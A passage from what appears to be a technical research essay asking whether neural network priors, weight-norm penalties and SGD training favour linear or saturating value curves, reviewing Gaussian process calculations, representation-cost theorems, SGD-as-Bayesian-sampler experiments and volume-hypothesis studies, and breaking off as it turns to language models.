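To settle the comparison for wide networks, a study would need to replace the three points with a fine grid, on ranges both shorter and much longer than the distance at which most kinks occur. It would also need to replace the single curves with a family of lines of many slopes and a family of saturating curves with many ceilings, some sharp and some gradual. Averaging the density over each family would keep the result from depending on one arbitrary ceiling. The study would have to state how it weights slopes and ceilings, because that choice replaces matching the scales.

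Rasmussen's noise term is a simple way to build in a tolerance. Adding a small variance to each diagonal entry of K averages the density over independent errors with that variance at each input. This reduces the penalty for a sharp corner, but as the grid gets finer, the corner's quadratic term would still grow without limit unless the variance rose in proportion to the number of points. A more direct method is to draw many curves from the joint normal distribution and count how many fall within the tolerance of each family. Drawing a curve at 100 inputs takes 100 correlated normal numbers, however many units the network has. The count would be unreliable for rare families, so for those the study would need the density or a sampling method designed for rare events.

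The researchers would then repeat the calculation with different depths and activation functions, and vary the input-weight, bias and output-weight variances separately. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* supplies a kernel for GELU. Ziomek and colleagues note that networks with layer normalisation and attention also have infinite-width limits, so the researchers could include these components of language models, computing kernels numerically where no formula is available. Each setting needs both ways of matching scale, because the erf example shows that using only one can be misleading.

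Finally, the study would sample finite networks at a few of these settings, including some where the infinite-width odds are close to even, because a small difference between finite and infinite networks could change which curve is more likely there. It would also train networks of several widths on examples from both families, since random sampling alone cannot show the effect of feature learning.

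## Weight norm as a substitute for prior mass

The prior mass of a curve depends on every weight setting that produces it, which makes it hard to calculate for a finite network. Many theorists instead consider only the setting with the smallest weight norm, which is the sum of the squared weights. The representation cost of a function is half the weight norm of that setting, with the half included only to simplify the formulas.

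One reason to use this cost is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its original form, weight decay is equivalent to adding a multiple of the weight norm to the training error. If two weight settings give the same function, the one with the smaller norm has the lower total, so training in effect penalises each function by its representation cost. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) call this cost "the actual inductive bias of learning".

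The other reason is that weight norm determines the probability density of random weights. If each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density of a weight setting is proportional to e to the power of minus half its weight norm. The highest density at which a function f occurs is therefore e^(−C) times the density at zero weights, where C is the representation cost of f. Each extra unit of cost lowers this highest density by 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) points out that this interpretation no longer strictly holds for most large models, because they use a newer form of weight decay that is separate from the training error.

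### Highest density and total mass

A function's prior mass depends on both the density and the volume of the region of weight space that produces it, so density at one point does not determine mass. The region can be tiny with high density, or huge with low density. The wide ReLU networks used for the Gaussian process formula show how much density and mass can differ. Their input weights and biases have variance 1, and their w output weights have variance 2/w.

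The zero function has the highest density, because every weight can be zero. A network can produce u = x for x ≥ 0 with the smallest weight norm by using one unit whose input weight a and output weight v satisfy av = 1. If each weight is measured relative to its variance, half the weight norm is ½(a² + wv²/2), where w is the number of units. This is at least √(w/2), so with 20,000 units the highest density for the line is e^100 times lower than for the zero function. But in the limit of infinite width, the line has at least 37% as much mass as the zero function, by the inequality for Gaussian processes.

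The mass is so much larger because random weights are almost never all close to zero. If we start from an ordinary random setting whose output is near zero and add 2a/w to each unit's output weight, where a is that unit's input weight, the output increases by approximately x. Each change is tiny compared with the usual spread of the output weights, and together they lower the log density by only about 1 nat on average. Almost every setting that produces zero therefore has a nearby setting that produces x.

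Density and mass can even rank two curves in opposite orders. In this network, the low saturating curve 0.1 × min(x, 1) needs about a fifth of the weight norm that x needs, so its highest density is greater at any width. But infinitely wide networks do not produce exact corners. As the tolerance tightens, the mass near this curve shrinks toward 0% of the mass near the zero function, while the mass near the line stays at 37%. The line therefore has more mass once the tolerance is tight enough.

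Ongie and colleagues also prove that no kernel has a norm that matches weight norm, so no version of the Gaussian process formula would rank all curves the same way weight norm does.

### The cost of a curve when biases are free

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the representation cost for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and any number of units. They left biases out of the weight norm, so a bias of any size is free. The cost of f is

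C(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral measures the total bending. For a curve made of straight pieces, it is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The second term adds the slopes at the far left and far right.

Both terms come from the weight norm of a single unit v × max(0, ax + b), which is ½(a² + v²). The unit's slope changes by |av| at its kink. Multiplying a and b by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so we can choose the scaling with the smallest norm. That norm is |av|, because ½(a² + v²) is at least |av|, with equality when a and v are the same size. The total norm is therefore at least the total bending. Each unit is also on at exactly one end of the number line, where its slope is av. The function's two end slopes therefore add up to the sum of av over all units, and the size of that sum can't exceed the total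 norm. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of these two lower bounds can always be reached.

A value function only has to cover amounts of zero or more, so we can extend it below zero in whatever way gives the smallest weight norm. The line u = x would have a norm of 2 if it had to hold for negative x too, because its end slopes add up to 2. If it can be flat below zero, it becomes max(0, x), a single unit with a norm of 1. The saturating curve min(x, c) also has a norm of 1, because it equals c − max(0, c − x), which is one unit plus a constant that adds nothing to the norm. This holds whether the ceiling c is 1 or a million.

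The logarithm log(1 + x) also needs a weight norm of 1. Its slope falls from 1 to 0, so its total bending is 1, although a network would need infinitely many units to reproduce it exactly. Any curve that starts with slope 1, never falls and never bends upwards needs the same weight norm. So with free biases, weight norm is the same for linear, diminishing-returns and saturating value functions that have the same initial slope.

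The tie breaks when both curves rise by the same total amount. Between 0 and 100, x/100 and min(x/10, 1) both rise from 0 to 1, but the weight-norm penalty is 0.01 for the line and 0.1 for the saturating curve. The penalties are proportional to the initial slopes, so the saturating curve's penalty is larger by the ratio of the range (100) to the point where it saturates (10). As with the Gaussian process odds, the line's advantage in nats depends on the unit of value. If both curves rose to 1,000, the advantage would be 90 nats instead of 0.09.

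Savarese and colleagues also trained networks of 20 and 100 units on ten points with a little weight decay. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but with different curves. Networks with two to four hidden layers did the same, which the researchers describe as anecdotal evidence that depth does not change the cost.

### Data that lie on a line

Suppose the training data show u = x at several amounts between 0 and 5. The theorem gives the weight norm required for each way of continuing the curve. The table lists some continuations that bend only outside the range of the data.

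| Slope to the right of the data | Slope to the left | Total bending | Sum of end slopes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every final slope s between 0 and 1 on the right can be paired with a slope of 1 − s on the left, for a total weight norm of 1. Steeper or falling continuations have a larger norm. The curve can also bend anywhere to the right of the data, so levelling off at 5 gives the same norm as levelling off at a million. Minimising the weight norm therefore does not favour an agent whose values keep rising over one whose values level off. The same is true if the data show diminishing returns, because every final slope from 0 up to the last slope in the data then gives the same norm.

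The tie depends on the second term in the formula. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that this term matters only in extreme cases, with very few points or an extreme slope. Perfectly straight data are such a case, because they require no bending. Suppose instead that the slope of the data starts and ends at 1 but wobbles in between, with total bending D. The curves with the smallest weight norm then have a final slope between D/2 and 1. Five wobbles from 1 to 1.2 and back give D = 2, so only a continuation with slope 1 has the smallest norm. Noise in examples of a linear value function can therefore break the tie in favour of linear values, even though it makes the examples look less linear.

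### What a penalty on biases changes

*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) includes the biases in the weight norm. A unit then contributes ½(a² + b² + v²) to the norm, and the smallest contribution that gives the same function is |v| × √(a² + b²). Since the unit's kink is at p = −b/a, this minimum equals |av| × √(1 + p²). A bend at p therefore adds √(1 + p²) times as much to the norm as the same bend at zero.

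The line u = x still needs a weight norm of 1 for x ≥ 0, because its only kink is at zero. A curve that levels off at c now needs √(1 + c²), which is 1.41 for c = 1 and 10.05 for c = 10. These values hold if the constant added to the output is still excluded from the norm. If the network had to build that constant out of hidden units, the saturating curve would need a norm up to 1 higher.

The penalty matches a distribution in which biases and input weights are equally spread out. It is larger for more distant kinks, which are also rarer under random normal weights. Both the penalty and this rarity depend on the unit of x. For example, the penalty for a ceiling at a million paperclips is only 1.41 if x is measured in millions.

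For data on a line from 0 to 5, levelling off at 5 now has a weight penalty of √26, or about 5.10, compared with 1 for continuing straight. With unit variances, the highest density for the straight continuation is about 60 times that for levelling off at 5. For similar data and a ten-unit network, counting signs and kinks gave odds of about 450 to 1 for staying straight over ever becoming exactly flat. Both methods favour the straight continuation, but the factor of 60 depends on the unit of value. It would be about 3,600 if the data had slope 2, whereas the count of signs and kinks does not use the size of the slope.

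The logarithm falls between the other two curves. It requires a weight norm of about 4.1 for x up to 100 and about 13.3 for x up to a million. At large x, its curvature shrinks like 1/x², but the norm needed per unit of curvature grows like x, so each tenfold increase in the range adds about 2.3 to the norm, without limit.

Researchers disagree about whether real training penalises biases. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, describe leaving biases out of weight decay as standard practice. But training tends to keep weights small even without weight decay, and Boursier and Flammarion argue that it does the same for biases, because the training steps treat biases and weights alike. In their experiments with 200 units, penalising the biases gave a curve with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data, while leaving them out gave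 many scattered kinks. When the starting weights were small, the curve had few kinks either way, which supports their argument. They acknowledge that in some regression problems training is known not to find the solution with the smallest norm.

### A free direct connection

Many of these theorems assume a direct connection from input to output. The network then computes sx + d plus the contributions of its ReLU units, and s and d are not penalised. A straight line needs no hidden units, so its penalty is 0. The penalty for any other curve is its total bending, weighted by √(1 + x²) if biases are penalised. The table gives the penalties for x ≥ 0 when all the curves have initial slope 1.

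| Curve | Free biases | Penalised biases | Free biases, direct connection | Penalised biases, direct connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| log(1 + x), up to 100 | 1 | 4.08 | 0.99 | 4.07 |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| min(x, 10) | 1 | 10.05 | 1 | 10.05 |

The direct connection therefore breaks the tie even when the norm excludes biases. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) proves that every minimum-norm fit in such a network continues beyond the data along the straight line through the last two points. The curve therefore rises without limit if the last two examples show value rising, and stays flat if they show it flat. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent with weight decay reaches these fits, but cites an earlier analysis in which SGD with random noise added to the training values leads to the same set of fits.

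Drabik and colleagues found one way the direct connection could help training reach the minimum. They studied classification, where the network only has to give outputs of at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. On a dataset of four points with free biases, a network without the connection had plateaus at costs of 7 and 11, above the minimum of 6, where training could stall. They proved that with the connection, every such stationary point has the minimum cost.

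The connection did not change which classifiers had the smallest weight norm, although it did matter for data on a line. The theorem assumes that the classes alternate at least three times along the number line, so the output must rise and fall repeatedly. This bending makes the end slopes irrelevant, as wobbles in the data do.

Hanin calls the unpenalised line non-standard and says it is there to keep the mathematics clean. Drabik and colleagues note that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, typically have skip connections. But an amount still has to enter and leave such a network through ordinary weights. If a line passes through one penalised input weight and one penalised output weight, its penalty is 1 again, the same as for a ReLU unit. An unpenalised line is therefore a poor model of a language model's skip connections, and the zeros in the table overstate the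 advantage of linear values there.

### Weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity

Musat proves a much broader result, which relates the smallest weight norm of a function to the length of the shortest program that computes it. The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over and gain one position of working memory at each step. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum size. For such networks,

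(smallest weight norm for f) / δ² ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

One half of the proof converts a network into a program that lists the network's non-zero weights and then simulates it. Every non-zero weight has size at least δ, so a network with a small weight norm has few non-zero weights. If there are N of them, each takes about log2 N bits for its position and a constant number of bits for its value, so the program takes about N × log2 N bits plus a constant multiple of N.

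The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large weight matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time and copies the pattern into working memory, where a fixed set of weights decodes the program and runs it. Each non-zero entry can be in many places, so its position stores about log2 K(f) bits, which explains the logarithm in the formula.

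The theorem holds only for very long programs, so it does not settle the question in favour of the line. In the invented language of sixteen symbols, u = x takes 4 bits and u = min(x, 10^6) takes 16, and the formula would give them weight norms of 2δ² and 4δ². But the matrix sizes in the proof make sense only for programs of more than 65,536 bits. Even for a program of about a million bits, the construction uses roughly 415,000 non-zero weights, eight times as many as the formula gives, before counting the circuit that runs the program. A better construction might use fewer, but Musat gives no bound that is tight for short programs.

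The slack is far larger than the 12 bits that separate the two curves. Musat's circuit for simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, uses four hidden units for every combination of machine state and tape symbol, so a machine with ten of each would need 400 units. In a network with 52,000 non-zero weights, recording the position of just one weight takes about 16 bits, which already exceeds the difference between the curves. The upper bound on prior mass fails here for the same reason. The theorem also covers functions that turn one string of symbols into another, so u = x would mean copying the digits of x, which is a different task from producing a number proportional to x.

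The result also does not carry over to prior mass. Musat considers ever larger looped networks with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small weight norm falls to zero, and if it stays finite, almost every network drawn produces no output. Giving each function a probability that shrinks exponentially with its weight norm also fails, because the number of functions grows faster than their probabilities shrink, so the probabilities sum to infinity. Musat therefore claims the link between weight norm and program length only for the single best solution under weight decay, and leaves open whether random weights favour short programs in such networks.

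## Whether training selects functions in proportion to prior mass

Prior mass describes random weights, so it matters for a trained network only if training follows it. The relevant quantity is the posterior, which is the prior mass that remains, rescaled to sum to one, after discarding the functions that do not fit the training data. For a function f that fits,

posterior of f = P(f) / P(data),

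where P(data) is the total prior mass of all the functions that fit. Someone who drew random weights repeatedly and kept the first setting that fitted the data would end up with f with exactly this probability. The disputed claim is that SGD, started from random weights and run until it fits the data, ends at f with nearly the same probability.

This rule can fail even for the two-input perceptron with weights w1 and w2. If the only training example maps the input 11 to 1, three functions with nonzero prior mass fit it: "x1 or x2", with mass 1/4, and the single-input functions "x1" and "x2", with mass 1/8 each. Their posterior probabilities are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

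Now suppose gradient descent trains the unit in very small steps. Half of all starting weights already fit the example. In the other half, w1 + w2 is negative. Both inputs are 1, so each step raises both weights equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. When the sum first passes zero, the smaller weight is still negative, so the unit computes x1 alone or x2 alone. If training continues with a loss that keeps falling as the output grows, both weights eventually become positive.

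| Function | Posterior | Share if training stops at the first fit | Share after much longer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 or x2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| x1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| x2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The results of training differ from the posterior in both columns, in opposite directions. The claim that training selects functions in proportion to prior mass can therefore only be an approximate claim about larger networks, and it needs experimental support.

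### Why training might follow prior mass

The oldest argument comes from physics. Gradient descent with a little random noise, equally strong in every direction, behaves like a particle jostled by heat. After long enough, the probability density of the weights θ settles to e^(−L(θ)/T), up to a constant, where L is the loss and T the strength of the noise. Adding T times half the weight norm to the loss changes the density to

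e^(−L(θ)/T) × e^(−½ × weight norm).

The first factor penalises a poor fit and the second is a normal prior, so their product is a Bayesian posterior. All parameter settings with zero loss keep their prior density.

In 2017, Mandt and colleagues developed this view of SGD as approximate Bayesian inference. The noise in SGD comes from the choice of training batches and is stronger in some directions than others, so SGD does not settle exactly on the posterior. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this uneven noise as generally pushing SGD towards wide, high-volume regions, though noise in the training labels can reverse the effect.

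Mingard and colleagues warn that the physical argument may hold only after impossibly long training, and they prefer one that doesn't require training to reach equilibrium. Each function occupies a region of weight space, and training from a random start ends in one of the regions that fit the data. If one region is 10^20 times as large as another, many more starting points probably lead to it, even if the path of training distorts the ratio by a factor of 100. They compare this with evolution, where a search first reaches roughly those RNA shapes that random sequences produce most often. The argument holds only if the regions differ enormously in size. In the perceptron, the prior masses differed by a factor of two, and stopping at the first fit reversed their order.

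### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

To test the claim in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels a network gives to 100 test images. With two possible labels, there are 2^100 functions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They repeated the training from a million random starts, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

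For the posterior, they used the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks of the same design. They conditioned it on the training labels, written as −1 and 1. They then drew a million samples of its outputs on the test images and took the sign of each output as the predicted label.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For each of these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function that fits the training data is only about 10^−30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

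The correlation held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network trained on 301 measurements of the ionosphere. Four variants of SGD, including Adam, gave similar results. Many of these experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which required a further approximation in estimating the posterior, and the match was looser. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network raised the probability of the best function found, both in the posterior and in training.

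The measured correlation covers a much smaller range than the posterior. Mingard and colleagues changed labels and found functions whose posterior probabilities differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude. But a million training runs cannot measure a probability below about one in a million, so the direct comparison covers at most six orders of magnitude. They only conjecture that SGD follows the posterior at lower probabilities.

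### Where the match weakens

The researchers describe the posterior as the first-order influence on training, but acknowledge second-order differences. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size grew from 32 images to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error at batch size 512 to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved the results. Gradient descent on an infinitely wide network, calculated with the neural tangent kernel, missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs.

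Trained networks differed much more from the posterior when 20% of the training images were given random labels. The average test error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Random labels spread the posterior over many more functions, so no single function had the overwhelming advantage that the argument from region sizes requires.

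With two data points and ReLU units, the Gaussian process favoured a linear continuation of the value curve over a saturating one by only 3.7 to 1. If training and the posterior agree only to within a factor of ten, training could still favour either curve.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Sampling the weights of a finite network directly avoids that objection.

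### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network made no training errors, a method they call guess-and-check. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis that, among weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy much more space than those that do badly. Researchers usually test this hypothesis by comparing average test accuracy, which is far coarser than comparing the probability of each function.

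Guess-and-check is feasible only for tiny datasets. A network that labelled at random would fit 16 examples from two classes about once in 65,536 draws, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the result to the size of the starting weights. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images, and collected 2,000 networks that fit those images with each method. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With He scaling, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check barely changed.

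The size of the weights affects only SGD. This ReLU network has no biases, so rescaling a layer rescales the output without changing any labels. Rescaling does change the cross-entropy loss, which is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. At m = 10, the loss and its slope are both about 0.00005. A network with large weights therefore has almost no gradient left once it fits the data, and SGD nearly stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images. The same thing happened in the perceptron, where longer training ended at "x1 or x2".

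In a second test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD reaches occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the data.

Peleg and Hein also criticised how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Multiplying a network's weights changes its loss without changing the labels it predicts, so Chiang and colleagues divided each output by a product of the sizes of the layers' weights, then compared networks with similar losses. Wider random networks did better in this comparison. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, wider random networks did worse. They based their main conclusions on average test accuracy,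 which needs no such correction. Extra width improved the average test accuracy of SGD but left that of guess-and-check about the same. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

### Measuring volumes instead of guessing

Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 training images. Larger training sets require estimating the volume of regions that random draws would never hit. Physicists face the same problem when they count the states of a material at a rare energy, and they call the logarithm of such a volume entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of their methods to a small network that had to separate points on spirals. Among the weights that fitted the training data, those with very high test accuracy filled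 the largest volume.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks, with training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples. They used simulated molecular motion to explore the weights, and found that the most common networks that fit the training data generalised as well as or better than those trained by SGD. The advantage faded as the networks became wider. These results are evidence for the volume hypothesis, about as clear as Peleg and Hein's evidence against it.

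Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of training data explains the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so measuring a volume means counting networks. Their base model has 75,958 weights, which gives about 10^22,866 possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

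The algorithm walks through the settings while keeping a running estimate of g. It makes each setting less attractive in proportion to how common its pair of accuracies is. If one pair has a million times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk spends a million times as long there. Giving each of those settings a millionth of the weight equalises the time, so the correction that produces equal time also reveals the ratio. The steps are:

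1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set all visit counts to zero, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine) and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to its visit count.
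5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for example until the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average number of visits. Then reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
6. Stop when the natural logarithm of f is at most 2^−17, which takes 17 reductions.

The corrections start large to cover the range quickly, then shrink to refine the estimate. Pakman and colleagues divided the accuracies into overlapping ranges, ran a walk for each range on a separate graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. They tracked only the six highest training accuracies, from five errors down to none, and a band of test accuracies about 10 percentage points wide around the most common value. Even so, the base model took 274 hours with 300 MNIST images, and a wider model took 645 hours with 600.

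Among settings with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy falls steeply on either side of a peak, so a randomly chosen fitting network would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. The researchers compared this accuracy with the accuracies of binary networks trained by SGD and by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. These are the test accuracies for the base model on MNIST, with the gaps in percentage points.

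| Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap | SGD | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 81.7% | 6.7 |

Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with both training methods, making twelve such comparisons. The gap shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 it shrank in eight and grew in four, though most of the increases were small compared with the variation between training runs. The peak of the count also narrowed with more data, so random fits became more alike. The researchers conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as data accumulate.

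A shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the gap between any two methods must shrink as both approach 100% accuracy, but the ratio of their error rates need not fall. On MNIST with the base model, a random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. The ratio of random-fit errors to SGD errors fell from 1.6 to 1.4.

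The amount of data also does not fully explain the disagreement. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments used 250 MNIST images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found gaps of 6.5 to 16.6 points. The two groups used different networks and methods, and binary weights may behave differently from continuous ones. Pakman and colleagues say their networks are not models of modern large-scale training.

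### Conflicting effects of width and depth

The studies also disagree about how well random fits generalise as networks grow. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices and has to recover a table of numbers from partial information. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices become wider and better as more matrices are multiplied. They describe the width result as the first canonical case where guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent.

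| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peleg and Hein | random fits about the same | random fits worse |
| Yang and colleagues | smaller advantage over SGD | – |
| Pakman and colleagues | random fits better in five of six cases | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | random fits worse | random fits better |

Greater width can prevent generalisation when a matrix is modelled as the product of two random matrices. Each entry of the product is a sum with one term for each unit of width. Different entries are uncorrelated, and as the width grows they become jointly normal and therefore independent. Fitting the known entries then gives no information about the missing ones. This particular failure does not carry over to value curves, because a ReLU network that receives a single amount x has correlated outputs at different amounts, whatever its width.

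Training can also do worse than a random fit. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly and hardens into glass. On this account, gradient-based training traps the network in a poor solution even though better ones occupy more volume. Training can therefore depart from prior mass in either direction, so we can't tell which value curve SGD favours just from knowing that it has its own bias.

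### Why test accuracy says little about value curves

If the training data show u = x for amounts from 0 to 5, one training method could always learn u = x and another always u = min(x, 10), and both would score perfectly on new amounts in that range. Equal test accuracy therefore does not show that two methods learn the same function beyond the training range. Mingard and colleagues compared whole sets of labels, which is a stricter test, but their test images came from the same collection as their training images.

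More examples between 0 and 5 would not settle the question, because they bring every method closer to the correct values there but a ReLU network can still bend anywhere beyond 5. The data also do not define a correct value at 100, so no method can be said to generalise better there. Pakman and colleagues raise a similar problem for the volume hypothesis, since whether a network generalises well depends on the test as well as on the training data. But the share of trained networks whose curves level off is well defined even without a correct answer.

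For one very wide network, theory gives that share exactly. It is the ReLU network from the Gaussian process examples, and the data are again u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Gradient descent with tiny steps on squared error gives

trained u(x) = starting u(x) − α0 × starting u(0) + α1 × (1 − starting u(1)).

The numbers α0 and α1 depend on x and on which weights change during training. At x = 2 they are −0.76 and 1.91 if only the output weights change, and −0.56 and 1.68 if both layers learn at the same rate. The starting outputs are jointly normal with known covariances, so the trained output is normal too. When only the output weights change, the trained output's distribution is exactly the posterior. In the table, a curve again counts as linear if u(2) is within ½ of 2, and as saturating if u(2) is within ½ of 1.

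| | Only output weights trained (the posterior) | Both layers trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of u(2) | 1.91 | 1.68 |
| Standard deviation of u(2) | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Linear | 70% | 58% |
| Saturating | 19% | 35% |

Training both layers reduces the linear curve's lead from 3.7:1 to about 1.65:1. The share of curves with values between 0.5 and 1.5 at x = 10 rises from about 2% to 4%. If the first layer learns much more slowly than the second, the shares return to those of the posterior. An ordinary choice about learning rates can therefore nearly double the share of saturating curves, even without noise, finite width or moving kinks.

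### A direct test with many random starts

Making the same comparison for a finite network requires training many copies of it. A good approach is to count functions as Mingard and colleagues did, but to classify each copy by the shape of its curve beyond the data instead of by its labels on test images.

An experimenter might use a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and train it on u = x at twenty amounts between 0 and 5. The experimenter would decide how to classify the curves before training. For example, a curve could count as linear if its average slope between 25 and 50 is within 0.25 of 1, as saturating if that slope is within 0.25 of 0, and as neither otherwise. The experimenter would then train 10,000 copies from independent random weights until each fits the data within a set tolerance, and record the share in each class and the number of runs that never fit.

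To estimate the posterior share, the experimenter draws random weights from the same distribution and keeps only the draws that meet the same tolerance. This guess-and-check method is infeasible for hundreds of images but takes little compute for an easy curve. In the wide ReLU network, about 1 random draw in 260 comes within 0.1 of both u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Fits are rarer with twenty points or a tighter tolerance. In those cases, the experimenter could use the Gaussian process formula for wide networks, or the Wang–Landau algorithm with the slope between 25 and 50 in place of test accuracy.

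Sampling error would be manageable. With 10,000 networks, a share of 19% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and even 100 networks would usually be enough to tell 19% from 35%. Measuring rare shapes, or comparing two shares that differ by only a point or two, would require more networks.

Training settings are harder to choose, because the image experiments show that they can determine the result. The experimenter would need to vary the size of the starting weights, the learning rate of each layer, the batch size, the weight decay and when training stops. For a fair comparison, the posterior has to use the same weight distribution as the training runs each time. A second dataset with diminishing returns between 0 and 5 would test whether the match depends on the data lying on a straight line.

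Peleg and Hein's second test provides a useful control. The experimenter can start training from random weights that already fit the values from 0 to 5 and count how many curves change class. Under squared error the gradient vanishes once the fit is exact, so the weights will move only if the tolerance is loose or training includes some weight decay. If many saturating curves became linear and few changed the other way, training rather than prior mass would explain the extra linear curves.

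## Measuring value curves in language models

A language model reads an amount as text, such as "you receive 5,000 dollars", rather than as a single number x. The text is split into short pieces called tokens, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token rather than a value u(x). To find a value curve, an experimenter has to infer one from the model's choices, or give the model a new output and train it to produce scores.

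Another difference is that the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights, while a language model usually acquires its values through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal about numbers, money and people's attitudes to both.

### How a language model represents an amount

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Suppose the hidden state's component along one direction grows in proportion to ln x, the natural logarithm of the amount x. If a later layer computes the value as a linear function of this component, u = w × ln x + b, the value has diminishing returns in x, as it does in a ReLU network that receives log(1 + x).

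Weight norm gives an idea of how much this matters. The table applies Savarese and colleagues' formula, with free biases, to a layer of ReLU units that takes either ln x or x as input. Every curve rises by 1 between x = 1 and x = 10^6.

| Curve | Cost if the layer reads ln x | Cost if the layer reads x in millions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ln x | 0.07 | 72,000 |
| ln x up to 1,000, then flat | 0.14 | 145,000 |
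| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(x, 1,000) | 2 | 1,000 |

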